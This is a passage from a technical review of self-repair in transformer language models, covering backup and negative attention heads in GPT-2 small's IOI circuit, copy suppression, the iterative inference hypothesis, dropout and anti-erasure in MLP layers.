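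Gong and colleagues tested this more directly by removing the name movers and freezing the eight backups at their outputs from the intact run, so that the backups kept their normal contribution but could not add to it. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.37, so the contrast is not very clear.

Other heads respond as well. Freezing the eight top-scoring heads in the conditional co-ablation ranking causes a drop of 0.90, although only half of them are known backups. Freezing eight heads chosen by a gradient-based method causes a drop of 1.36, and none of those is a known backup. Removing the name movers also raised the direct contribution of the 133 heads that are neither name movers nor backups from −0.77 to +0.39, an increase of 1.17, compared with 1.11 for the backups. These 133 include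 the two negative heads, whose response has a different explanation.

The eight named backups therefore supply about half of the extra support from attention heads. Even with the name movers and these backups all ablated, eleven heads in total, GPT-2 small kept about half of its original logit difference and was 71 percent accurate on the task, so other components must also compensate for the loss of the name movers.

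### How a backup head responds

A backup head needs some way to respond to the absence of the regular head. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found one in how later heads direct their attention.

When a name mover copies "Mary", the vector it writes also feeds into the queries of later heads. McDougall and colleagues found that this vector makes the backup heads attend less to "Mary". Without the name movers, the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and raise its logit, because they copy what they attend to. By contrast, negative heads attend more to a name when the name movers are copying it, and they lower its logit.

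| Type of head | Response when name movers copy a name | Effect of attending to that name |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | Attends to it less | Raises its logit |
| Negative | Attends to it more | Lowers its logit |

Part of the evidence comes from the model's weights alone. McDougall and colleagues took the 141 names that are single tokens in GPT-2 small's vocabulary. For each name, they combined the matrices that determine what a name mover writes with those that determine where a later head attends. They could then rank all 141 names by how strongly the later head would attend to them after the name mover copied that one. For backup heads, the copied name tended to rank near the bottom, meaning that these heads would attend to it less than to most other names.

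The calculation involves no ablation, so the influence it measures is present in the intact model and can't be a side effect of damaging the model. Whenever the name movers copy a name, they reduce the backups' attention.

Gong and colleagues' measurements fit this account. After the name movers were removed, the size of the backups' outputs grew by only 15 percent, while their combined contribution to the logit difference roughly tripled. Most of the change must therefore be in the content of their outputs, as one would expect if their attention shifts from one word to another.

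Backup heads attend less to a name that is already predicted, but how they do this is still unclear. The important signal must be somewhere in the name mover's output other than the part that raises the logit of "Mary", and researchers do not know what it encodes. McDougall and colleagues tested whether the backups hold back because that part makes the stream already favor "Mary". They removed it from what the later heads' queries received from the name movers, leaving the rest, and this made little difference for most backup heads. When they added extra copies of it to the queries, the backups did not attend less to "Mary" in the way this explanation predicts.

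### Weaker evidence outside the IOI task

GPT-2 small on IOI sentences is the only case with a published list of backup heads. To go beyond that case, Gong and colleagues used freezing as the standard for comparison. After ablating a primary set of heads, they froze each remaining head in turn and recorded how much more performance the model lost, which measures how much that head contributes to the repair. They then checked whether conditional co-ablation, run on separate prompts, ranked the heads in a similar order.

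They did this for four kinds of primary set in GPT-2 small (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate token heads), each with three forms of prompt. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged 0.123, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The average was 0.204 for name movers, 0.193 for induction heads, 0.066 for S-inhibition heads and 0.030 for duplicate token heads. The method finds the known backups well, but it poorly predicts how much each head in the network repairs, even on the task where it works best.

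Gong and colleagues also tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family, from Pythia-160M to Llama 3.1 8B, on repeated sequences of random tokens. In each model, they ablated the four strongest induction heads together with ten more heads chosen by conditional co-ablation. This did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as ablating the four with ten random heads. It did more damage than ablating the four with the ten next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight models. Heads chosen by a gradient-based method that doesn't use the damaged model did slightly more damage on average than those chosen by conditional co-ablation (6.86 times the damage done with random heads, against 6.70).

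These results show that other heads contribute to the same behavior in many models. They are not good evidence for dormancy, because the test measures total damage and does not show whether the additional heads became more important after the first four were ablated. If methods that look only at the intact model find heads whose ablation does as much damage, many of the additional heads were probably detectable before any ablation.

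### Are the backups dormant?

The most obvious objection to the word "dormant" is that the eight backup heads together add 0.57 logits before anything is ablated. That is only about 0.07 per head, compared with 0.84 for each name mover. Head 10.6 is a typical backup, and its contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 after ablation. But in the intact model it already puts 29 percent of its attention on the right name. The average is 19 percent for the eight backups and 3 percent for other heads.

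The ablation results are harder to reconcile with dormancy. Removing the eight backups from the intact model lowered the logit difference by 0.30, slightly more than the 0.28 from removing the three name movers. Based on ablation alone, either group could be the reserve for the other. Gong and colleagues treat perfect dormancy as a limiting case and accept that real backups have some effect in the intact model. This is reasonable, but it gives up the strict distinction between a spare part and a redundant one.

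The tests with mismatched heads show that the backup heads respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. But any later head whose attention depends on the name movers' output would do the same, even if it were not held in reserve. The tests therefore do not restore the view that dormant backup heads take over.

Gong and colleagues also scaled down the name movers' outputs in four equal steps. The average loss from ablating one backup rose from 0.047 with the name movers intact to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, the last with their outputs at zero. Random heads showed no such rise. This supports a causal link, since a stronger intervention produces a stronger response. It is also evidence against a switch that operates only when the name movers fail completely, although individual heads could still have thresholds that the average hides.

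A nearly straight line cannot show that the backups were dormant until the name movers failed, because the same line would appear if the name movers always suppressed the backups in proportion to their own output. Ahmad and colleagues argue for an account of this kind, in which ablation releases a response that was already in place.

Rushing and Nanda question whether backup heads are a distinct type of head. They saw the backup name movers copy names in ordinary text with nothing ablated. On IOI sentences, they gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to move names too. This intervention is equivalent to zeroing everything between the two groups, so it removes the name movers' influence along with much else. The result suggests that both groups respond to the same cue, and that the backups do less on IOI sentences mainly because the name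 movers come first.

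## The view that several heads can do the same job, and why training might produce them

The "backup" heads in GPT-2 small may be ordinary name-copying heads that sit later in the network, rather than dedicated spares. If several heads can copy names, the earliest ones do most of the copying and leave the later ones little to add. When a researcher ablates the early heads, the later ones copy the name, as they would on any text where the early heads failed to copy it.

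### Drafting a prediction layer by layer

Rushing and Nanda connect this view to the iterative inference hypothesis, which is the idea that the residual stream holds a draft of the final prediction and each layer reduces the remaining error. They trace the idea to work on residual networks from 2017 and 2018. Some of the support comes from the logit lens, which converts the stream after an intermediate layer into logits as if the network ended there. The right token tends to emerge gradually as many components add to the stream, and a model can still be fairly accurate without its last layer.

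If several heads can do the same job, self-repair doesn't need a dedicated mechanism. An early component writes a signal to the residual stream that a task, such as copying a name, needs doing. The first head able to do the task responds to the signal, and probably also writes a second signal that marks the task as complete. If that head is ablated, the first signal remains and nothing marks the task as complete, so the next head able to do it responds instead.

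An invented example shows how much of the observed pattern this could produce. Suppose the right answer needs 4 logits of support, and three identical heads in successive layers each supply half of what is still missing.

| Condition | Head A | Head B | Head C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| A ablated | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B ablated | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| C ablated | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

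Each ablation lowers the output by the same 0.5 logits, although A directly contributes four times as much as C. The later heads make up for 75 percent of the loss of A, 50 percent of the loss of B and none of the loss of C. An experimenter who ablated A would see C's contribution double and might call C a backup, yet the three heads differ only in position. Ablating C lowers the output by 0.5 logits in the intact network and by 1 logit once A is gone. The jump in the backups' importance that Gong and colleagues measured therefore can't be used to tell whether the backups were dormant spares or were already sharing the work.

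### Heads that respond to work already done

Rushing and Nanda's finding that backup heads copy names when given the name movers' input fits this hypothesis. The hypothesis also requires the name movers to come in earlier layers than the backups, which Rushing and Nanda say they do, but this is true of only some pairs. The name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and two of the eight backups, 9.0 and 9.7, are also in layer 9. No name mover's output reaches those two, so they write the same vectors whether or not the name movers are there. Only the final normalization can change how much their output counts. Four more backups share layer 10 with the third name mover and can respond only to the loss of the other two. The hypothesis that a later head does what an earlier one has left undone can therefore apply to at most six of the eight backups.

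An experiment on how heads respond to their own output gives more direct evidence. Rushing and Nanda recorded a head's output, then ran the model again with that output added to the head's input. Some heads, which they call self-repressing, contributed less in the second run. Their main example is head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium. When they added its output at one, three and five times its normal size, its direct effect fell in proportion. A head whose output signals to later heads that a task is complete should behave this way, because its own input now contains that signal.

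No head reads its own output in a normal run, so the experiment matters only if other heads respond to the same signal. Normalization could also explain why some heads contribute less when they receive their own output. Adding a large vector increases the size of the stream, and LayerNorm then shrinks everything else the head reads. But this can't explain all of the results, since Rushing and Nanda also found self-reinforcing heads, which contribute more when they receive their own output, and heads that showed a mixture of the two behaviors. The experiment shows that some heads respond to their own output, but not how common such heads are.

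An experiment on Pythia-1B by Gupta and colleagues gives stronger evidence that heads share work, although they ran it for another purpose. They ablated heads that had contributed 0.80 logits in favor of the right name in IOI sentences. The contributions of other heads then rose by 1.11 logits in total, with a single head accounting for most of the increase. Holding that head at its normal output lowered the model's result by only 0.10 logits, and the model still did slightly better than when intact. When they also held two negative heads at their normal outputs, the model lost 0.82 logits, about as much as the ablated heads had contributed.

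The negative heads had barely changed after the original ablation. They seem to have compensated only when the main replacement could not, which would be strange if each component had a fixed backup role. A later component would behave this way if it responded to what is still missing, or to how strongly the residual stream already favors the name.

It is less clear how later heads detect that a task is complete. In GPT-2 small, McDougall and colleagues found that the name movers' output directly steers the backups' attention away from the copied name. If the same were true in Pythia, hiding that output from the backups alone should increase their contribution. Gupta and colleagues removed the name-retrieving heads' output from the input to selected backups, while every other component still received it. The backups' contribution stayed about the same or fell slightly, whereas fully ablating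 the name-retrieving heads raised it. The signal in Pythia must therefore reach the backups largely through other components, or by several routes at once.

### Jobs that later heads cannot pick up

Rushing and Nanda also list evidence against iterative inference. The network does not appear to repair the loss of induction heads or previous token heads. Some jobs belong to circuits that the network cannot easily repeat in later layers. In the IOI circuit, for example, the S-inhibition heads must write their signal before the name movers determine where to attend, so a head in the last layer that wrote the same signal would be too late to help. Some jobs may also take too much computation for several heads to do them separately.

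However, the evidence on induction and previous token heads is weak. It is anecdotal, and these heads often work through other heads, in which case the usual measurement of self-repair is least reliable. The argument from timing is better. If it is right, iterative inference can explain repair only near the end of a computation, when a head's result goes almost directly to the output. Most of the measured self-repair is in later layers, as we would then expect, but the measurement also works best there.

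Gupta and colleagues found less repair in a model with more heads able to do the job, which also contradicts a simple version of the hypothesis. By their criterion, Pythia-1B has 27 heads that retrieve names from the context, and Pythia-12B has 389. Yet Pythia-1B more than made up for the lost contribution, while Pythia-12B restored only about a third of it. The criterion is loose, so many of the 389 heads may do little on this task, but the number of capable heads doesn't determine the amount of repair.

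Drafts also don't improve as steadily as the hypothesis might suggest. When Gupta and colleagues applied the logit lens to intact Pythia models, the four smaller ones favored the right name over the wrong one more strongly in the middle of the network than at the end. The two largest favored it most strongly at the output. But these results depend on the scoring method. When the researchers compared the right name with the average of all other tokens, the score peaked at the last layer in all six models.

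Patrawala and colleagues offer a more general challenge to the idea that layers steadily build on each other. They compared the directions of the vectors that different layers write, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In models such as Llama 3 and Gemma, the similarity between adjacent layers averaged about −0.2, while layers further apart were mostly unrelated or slightly aligned. The next layer almost entirely cancels some of the strongest parts of what the previous layer wrote and reinforces others by about half.

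They suggest that layers alternate between proposal and rejection. At the last three digits of "1,808,202", one layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million" as candidates for the scale of the number, and the next would use the context to remove the wrong ones. They did not test this directly. Removing a wrong guess also reduces error, so the finding is compatible with iterative inference in the broad sense. But it counts against the narrower view that each layer only adds what is missing, as the heads do in the invented example. This objection doesn't apply to GPT-2, which lacks this opposition.

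### Redundancy without repair

Researchers knew well before anyone measured self-repair that trained networks could lose parts without much harm. McGrath and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Veit and colleagues removed layers from trained residual networks for image classification. They found that these networks behave like ensembles of shallower networks and concluded that layers often do not depend on one another.

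An ensemble can also lose a member with little damage, but it does so without self-repair. If the members work independently and the network adds up their outputs, ablating one removes only that member's contribution, which is small because there are many members. Self-repair instead requires a later component to change its output when an earlier one is missing, a kind of dependence that Veit and colleagues often failed to find.

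In 2019, Michel, Levy and Neubig showed that researchers could remove individual attention heads from transformers without significantly reducing performance. Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may be part of the reason. But *UniDrop* (2021) cites that work, along with another 2019 study, as showing that a small share of heads dominates attention. In that case, removing most heads would do little harm because those heads contributed little in the first place.

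Comparing a late head's direct effect with the damage from removing it can help distinguish the two explanations. Results on which heads can be safely removed don't include this comparison, so they are at best indirect evidence that several heads share a job.

### Dropout and other reasons training might favor repair

Self-repair has no obvious use in a finished model, so its benefit may lie in training. This idea fits Wang and colleagues' suspicion that dropout leads to backup heads, since these heads would compensate for the random failures that dropout causes during training.

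McGrath and colleagues write that Chinchilla 7B disproves the hypothesis that dropout causes self-repair, because the model self-repairs but was trained without dropout. Llama-7B also self-repairs and was probably trained without dropout, since its developers do not report using it. But these models show only that self-repair can arise without dropout. Dropout could still increase the amount of self-repair.

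A proper test would compare models that differ only in dropout, and such models exist. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes versions of Pythia with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, trained with dropout rates of 0, 10 and 30 percent. The models without dropout were the most capable and were easier to edit. Easier editing would make sense if dropout spreads information over more components, but editing a model is not the same as ablating a head. The researchers released the models, so others could ablate matching heads in each version and compare the repair.

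Ordinary dropout usually removes scattered values rather than whole heads. *UniDrop* describes two methods, DropHead and HeadMask, that drop entire heads during training to prevent a few from dominating. If backup heads develop because training prepares the model for missing heads, models trained with these methods should show far more self-repair than others.

McGrath and colleagues instead propose "natural dropout", in which training itself might occasionally break a component when one weight update disrupts something an earlier update built. A network that tolerated such failures would train better, even if the tolerance had no value after training. They stress that this is conjecture. They also mention superposition as another suggested explanation, but they don't say how it would produce repair. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their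 directions overlap. This overlap might spread each job over several heads.

Iterative inference suggests a simpler reason, which does not require damage during training. Earlier heads work better on some texts than on others. A name mover may attend only weakly to the right name, or it may make the answer nearly certain before later heads act. A later head lowers the training loss on ordinary text if it adds support for the answer when the prediction so far is weak, and little when it is strong. Ablating an earlier head may give the later head much the same input as an unusually weak prediction would. This would explain why models can compensate for a disturbance that never occurred in training, but no experiment has yet shown that self-repair arises this way.

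### When does repair appear during training?

Researchers have not published a study that follows self-repair through pretraining, but several have tracked related changes. Tigges and colleagues found that individual heads in Pythia-160M gained and lost jobs during training. Head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, head 5.9 stopped acting as the main successor head, a type that raises the logit of the next item in a series, such as "12" after "11". Head 11.0 took on more of that work at the same point. The model's performance on the related tasks stayed stable.

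Heads change jobs on other tasks too. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracks which heads matter most when Pythia models make a verb agree with its subject. In Pythia-410M, the top three heads changed during every training run, and the most important head changed in six of them.

These changes are the closest thing to the component failures that natural dropout requires. Tigges and colleagues consider it plausible that self-repair helps keep performance stable during them, but leave the mechanism to future work. Weights change throughout training, so the new heads may have learned the job while the old ones lost it. A researcher could test this by ablating head 4.6 shortly before it stops moving names. If other heads take over without further training, they were already able to compensate.

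Gupta and colleagues examined negative heads, which oppose a model's prediction, in four Pythia models at ten points in training each. The heads generally lowered the right name's logit more when that name had built up a larger excess lead in the middle layers. This fits the idea that negative heads develop to correct the excess, but the researchers only observed the excess and the heads' effect changing together.

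In OLMo 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, Patrawala and colleagues saw no consistent opposition between adjacent layers at 5 percent of training. The opposition had appeared in the middle layers by 21 percent, or about half a trillion tokens, and then grew stronger. The Pythia models show self-repair after only 300 billion tokens of training in total. The two families differ in many ways, but the comparison suggests that self-repair can develop before this opposition does.

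The only direct measurement of self-repair during training comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 small on 6,360 IOI sentences for up to 100 passes through the data. Self-repair after ablation of name mover 9.9 grew steadily at first and then changed abruptly. They suggest that dropout and a growing number of backup heads may be responsible, but they tested neither idea.

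Much of that growth may be a matter of scale. Chhabra and colleagues measured self-repair in logits, and the model's average logit difference between the two names also rose sharply, to 11.56 after three passes and 26.83 after 100, so self-repair would seem to grow strongly even if the share repaired stayed constant.

The results for head 10.10, one of the original backups, are more informative. After three passes, it behaved like a regular name mover, and its direct contribution had grown from 0.4 to 1.8 logits with no other heads ablated. A little extra training on the task removed the distinction between backup and name mover, as one would expect if both had the same ability to begin with.

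### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Unlike ablation, damaged text is common in ordinary use, because users make typing errors and scanning software drops or misreads words. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied how models still reach the right answer when part of their input is wrong.

Their most controlled experiment used small transformers with attention layers but no MLP layers, trained from scratch to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The training sequences contained no errors, but for the tests the researchers corrupted between 10 and 90 percent of the numbers in a sequence without changing the right continuation. The larger model, with ten layers, still gave the exact answer about half the time when 40 percent were corrupted.

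To find where the corruption mattered, Garg and Beck ran the model on a corrupted sequence and replaced its activations at chosen positions with those from the correct sequence. In the first layer, replacing activations at a corrupted position changed the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as replacing them at an uncorrupted position. By the fourth or fifth layer the pattern had reversed, and in the last layers almost all of the effect was at the final position. They found the same broad pattern in pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. But any transformer has to move information to the final position to make a prediction, so the pattern alone doesn't reveal a repair mechanism.

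They also ablated four, six or all eight heads in one layer of the ten-layer model. Accuracy on corrupted sequences, averaged over the choice of layer, changed little. In most layers, therefore, recovery does not seem to depend on a special set of repair heads, which fits the view that several heads can do the same job. One layer could still be important, since a complete failure there would lower the average by only a tenth.

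Fine-tuning with half the numbers corrupted made the ten-layer model much more tolerant of corruption. It could then reach the same 50 percent accuracy with 90 percent corruption, and its accuracy on correct sequences fell only from 99.9 to 99.7 percent. Fine-tuning with 90 percent of the numbers corrupted reduced accuracy on correct sequences to 60 percent. In Llama-3-8B, the gains from similar training were less consistent and depended on the task and the type of corruption.

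Garg and Beck treat recovery from bad input as related to self-repair but distinct from it. A corrupted number sequence still contains many correct numbers, and a model can work out the rule from those without restoring anything. After an ablation, the input is intact but the network has lost one of its means of using it. Ordinary training text contains plenty of errors, so training can teach large language models to handle missing or misleading information, and this might also help them when a head is missing. The small number models weren't trained on such errors and still recovered, which makes it more plausible that a network can become robust to damage without being trained to handle it.

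## The view that suppressing components fall silent

Later components can also compensate for a lost head by suppressing less, without taking over the head's function. Some heads and neurons lower the logit of a token that earlier components promote. When a researcher ablates a head that promoted the token, these later components have less to counteract and subtract less, so the logit falls by less than the head had contributed.

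In an example from Rushing and Nanda, a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Without the head, the neuron has nothing to respond to and subtracts nothing, so the net gain is 0. Ablating the head therefore lowers the logit by only 0.3, and self-repair is −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7. The neuron's normal behavior is erasure, and Rushing and Nanda call its disappearance anti-erasure.

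The table compares this example with two invented ones.

| Later component | Intact total | Total without the head | Fall in the logit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes the head | 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Takes over from the head | 1.0 + 0 = 1.0 | 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Always subtracts 0.7 | 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0 − 0.7 = −0.7 | 1.0 | 0 |

Self-repair looks the same whether a component stops suppressing the ablated head's effect or takes over the head's work. The two cases differ only in the intact model, where a suppressing component makes a negative contribution. A negative contribution alone doesn't show erasure, because the component may be responding to something other than the head. Rushing and Nanda therefore count it as erasure only if the head causes it.

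### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

The best-understood suppressor is head 10.7 of GPT-2 small (also written L10H7), one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. McDougall and colleagues studied it on OpenWebText, a copy of the kind of web text GPT-2 learned from. They call its main role copy suppression and describe it in three steps, here for the text "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text, in this case "love".
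2. Head 10.7 picks up this prediction in its query and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love". Other tokens, including the correct "war", become more probable as a result.

The head's weights support the second and third steps. To test the third, McDougall and colleagues calculated how the head would change every logit if it attended to only one token, and repeated this for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. For 84.70 percent of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

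In the second step, they gave the head a query that contained only the prediction of one token and compared its attention to all tokens. For 95.72 percent of the vocabulary, the head attended most to the predicted token. The match was much weaker when the query represented a token in the text instead of a predicted one. This suggests that the head doesn't simply match similar vectors, which it could do because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end.

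The head also behaves this way on real text. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5 percent of positions where ablating the head did the most harm. These positions account for half of the head's total benefit to the model. In 80 percent of the sample, an earlier layer strongly predicted a token from the text, the head attended to that token, and that token was among those the head suppressed most.

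Finally, they removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept only its attention to the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' logits. This preserved 76.9 percent of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions, measured by how far the output probabilities moved from those of the intact model.

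The 76.9 percent figure drops to 45 percent when the measure is how much the loss changes at each position, regardless of direction. It is also less distinctive than it sounds, because the filters preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads. Still, head 10.7 scored highest of all the heads tested, and copy suppression explained 88.1 percent of its effect at the positions where the head mattered most.

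### Why suppress a likely answer?

A model's training loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so confident mistakes produce a high loss. Suppose copying an earlier word is right 80 percent of the time in some kind of text, but the early layers give that word a probability of 95 percent and the only alternative 5 percent. The average loss is then 0.64. If a later head subtracts about 1.56 from the copied word's logit, the word's probability falls to 80 percent and the average loss falls to 0.50. The head slightly raises the loss in the four cases out of five where copying is right, but lowers it by much more in the fifth.

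Head 10.7 shows a similar pattern. McDougall and colleagues found that it hurts at almost as many positions as it helps, though it helps on average. Most heads make the model more confident, whereas head 10.7 and the other negative heads spread probability over more tokens and reduce overconfidence.

This may not be why such heads develop in training. McDougall and colleagues also suggest that the heads might correct early heads that copy too readily, or offset a model's tendency to repeat the current token when it uses one matrix for both input and output. The second idea can't be the whole explanation, because weaker copy suppression also appears in Pythia models, which use separate matrices. Those models were also trained without dropout, so copy suppression doesn't require it.

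### How much of the IOI repair it explains

McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers on IOI sentences and recorded how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference rose. The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39 percent of the total rise. Gupta and colleagues attributed about a third of the repair in GPT-2 XL to suppressing heads.

To check that the name movers cause the suppression, McDougall and colleagues replaced only the name mover output that the negative heads receive with output from sentences containing three unrelated names. The negative heads then no longer singled out "Mary". The gap between their attention to "Mary" and to the first "John" shrank to 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

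Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 began to raise the logit difference after they ablated the name movers. Falling silent doesn't explain this, because a suppressor that stopped would only see its contribution rise to zero. Copy suppression could still explain it if the head then attended slightly more to "John", the wrong name, than to "Mary", since suppressing "John" also raises the difference. The near-equal attention in McDougall and colleagues' experiment makes this shift plausible, but they did not observe it.

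Suppressors can also compensate for each other. When head 10.7 lowers a token's logit, it leaves less for head 11.10 to suppress. If head 10.7 is ablated, the prediction reaches head 11.10 at full strength, and head 11.10 suppresses it more. McDougall and colleagues estimate that this interaction accounts for up to half of head 10.7's indirect effect on the loss. The same mechanism makes a suppressor stop suppressing when the prediction it targets disappears.

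### What copy suppression leaves unexplained

In the IOI task, 61 percent of the repair by attention heads comes from heads other than the negative heads. Much of that comes from the backup name movers, which respond to the name movers in the opposite way from the negative heads.

Even the negative heads only partly fit the simple account, in which they detect how strongly the residual stream favors "Mary". When McDougall and colleagues added more of the direction that raises the logit of "Mary" to these heads' queries, the heads attended more to "Mary". They also split the name movers' output into that direction and the remainder, and calculated how much each part increased head 10.7's attention to "Mary" relative to "John". The remainder had a slightly larger effect, and the researchers do not know what it encodes.

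The same gap appears on ordinary text. When the researchers recalculated the head's attention using only the predicted token's direction, they recovered 25 percent of its effect. They recovered 61 percent when they also allowed for related words and fitted a scale and an offset for every token. Many of the remaining failures involved capitalized words, which suggests that the method missed some cases of copy suppression rather than that the head does something else.

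The head often suppresses a close variant of the token it attends to more than the token itself. After "private prisons", for example, it suppresses "prison". In 42 percent of the cases with strong attention, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but not the first. In nine out of ten of these cases, the most suppressed token was a variant of the attended one, such as a plural, a capitalized form or another form of the same verb.

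There is less evidence from other models. In GPT-2 medium, the test of attention weights picked out two of the three heads that most opposed the right answer in the IOI task. In a separately trained model of GPT-2 small's size, one head opposed the right name less after the name movers were ablated, as expected. But in the intact model it had attended equally to both names, so it was not suppressing copies the way head 10.7 does.

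### Erasure in late MLP layers

The MLP response that McGrath and colleagues found in Chinchilla 7B is anti-erasure at the level of whole layers. After an ablation, the late MLP layers still lowered the predicted token's logit in much the same pattern across depth, but by less. Each of these layers contains thousands of neurons, and we can't tell from a layer's total effect whether a few suppressors or a general shift produced the change.

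Rushing and Nanda therefore looked at individual neurons. They ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, whose output passes through only one more layer, and selected the 2 percent of tokens on which the last MLP layer repaired the most. For each token, they picked the neuron that repaired the most. In most cases, this neuron lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward. The layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit, so a layer can contain important suppressors even if its total contribution is positive.

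A few neurons often account for much of the self-repair. Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in each of four models and examined the 2 percent of tokens on which that head's direct effect was highest. In Llama-7B, where they ablated head 30.8, a single neuron in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect on more than 40 percent of these tokens. The layer has 11,008 neurons, so an equal split of the full direct effect would give each less than 0.01 percent.

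Choosing the top neuron separately for each token exaggerates how concentrated the repair is. Thousands of neurons change after an ablation, and one of them will always have the largest helpful change. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 60 percent of the neurons hardly change and that the other 40 percent make small changes that largely cancel out. The contributions of the top few can then add up to more than the layer's total repair, because many other neurons make the loss slightly worse.

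The suppressing neurons also vary with the text. For each of the tokens on which the network repaired head 10.11 most, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that contributed most to the repair. No neuron appeared on more than 16 percent of the lists. The same neurons often recurred within one prompt, which would make sense if different neurons suppress different groups of tokens. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is a much more general suppressor, since it acts on most of the vocabulary in the same way.

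### Opposition at the output

Anti-erasure can explain self-repair in general only if opposition is common in intact models. By one measure, it is very common. Oskin divided the logit of each predicted token among individual MLP neurons and attention channels (a head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels). Across 18 models, the negative contributions typically totaled seven times the net contribution. A net contribution of 10 logits would therefore consist of about 80 logits of support and 70 of opposition.

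But little of this opposition seems to target particular tokens. In each of six models, Oskin compared a hundred pairs of positions where the last four tokens were the same but earlier context led the model to confidently predict different tokens. At each position, one of these two tokens won and the other lost. In at least 95 percent of pairs, the losing token still had positive net support, but less than the winner. Components opposed the losing token no more than any other token.

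Removing components gave a similar result. Removing the eight strongest supporters of the winning token changed the prediction on 30 to 72 percent of pairs, depending on the model. Removing the eight strongest opponents of the losing token made that token win on only 8 to 26 percent, and Oskin reports that the same would happen for any token.

GPT-2 small was one of the six models, so this seems to conflict with the evidence on head 10.7. The two results may be compatible, because copy suppression applies only to words already in the text, and removing eight channels would leave most of a 64-channel head in place. Oskin attributes the rest of the opposition to layers moving and rearranging information in the residual stream. In his main model, a fixed linear transformation of a layer's input accounts for about three quarters of what the layer writes, whatever token the model is about to predict.

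Most of the opposing total is therefore weak evidence for erasure. Components can lower a logit without responding to anything that raises it, as in the last row of the table, and these components provide no repair after an ablation.

### Opposition between neighboring layers

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether how strongly a layer opposes the previous layer's output depends on that output. In Llama 3.1 8B, they scaled one layer's contribution to the next layer's input. The next layer opposed the contribution more when it was doubled and less when it was shrunk, and the relationship was nearly linear. When they removed the contribution, the next layer's output often pointed in the same direction as the removed output, particularly early in the network.

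Most of the opposition appears to come from MLP layers. Their outputs tend to point against those of the previous MLP layer and of the attention layer just before them, whereas the outputs of attention layers tend to align with one another. Opposition was most frequent at numbers, dates, punctuation and line breaks, and least frequent at ordinary words such as "sustainability". It also increased with the amount of preceding text. Patrawala and colleagues took this as support for their idea of proposal and rejection, since the meaning of a digit or a colon depends heavily on the surrounding text.

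*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, December 2026) casts doubt on that interpretation. Dam and Gopalakrishnan replaced one layer's output with other vectors of the same size and measured how strongly the next layer resisted each. If the resistance depended on content, the next layer should resist a random direction much less than the real output. In nine of the ten models tested, it resisted the real output only 1.11 to 1.26 times as strongly as a random direction.

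In the six models with the clearest opposition, 55 to 70 percent of the opposition would remain if the next layer opposed the real output only as much as a random direction. Most of the rest was extra opposition to the kinds of vectors the previous layer usually writes. At most 12 percent was specific to what the previous layer had written for that token. In three models with little opposition, only 40 to 50 percent would remain, which met a condition Dam and Gopalakrishnan had set in advance for rejecting their claim that most of the opposition is not specific.

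The researchers also split the previous layer's output into parts that improved the prediction and parts that worsened it. In seven models, the next MLP layer resisted both at nearly the same rate. The test could have detected selective rejection, since it detected an artificial mechanism they had added to remove a quarter of the most harmful parts.

### A leak that resembles suppression

Dam and Gopalakrishnan trace the resistance to a detail of newer MLP layers. Each neuron in these layers takes two weighted sums of the residual stream, passes one through a function that acts as a gate, and multiplies the result by the other. When the gate is closed, the usual functions, SiLU and GELU, give slightly negative values instead of the ideal zero, down to −0.28 for SiLU. The neuron therefore still writes a small negative multiple of what it reads. If it writes in the same direction as it reads,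 it subtracts a little of what is already there. Between 62 and 83 percent of gates are closed at any one token, so these small subtractions add up.

When the researchers set the negative values to zero in one MLP layer at a time, the average cosine similarity between neighboring layers' outputs rose from −0.18 to −0.03 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and from −0.22 to +0.03 in Llama-3.2-1B. They also trained the Qwen model further while gradually removing the negative values throughout, and the similarity ended at +0.02, compared with −0.17 in a model trained further without the change. The altered model predicted text less well, but neighboring layers' outputs still opposed each other in models whose predictions the researchers had worsened by the same amount in other ways.

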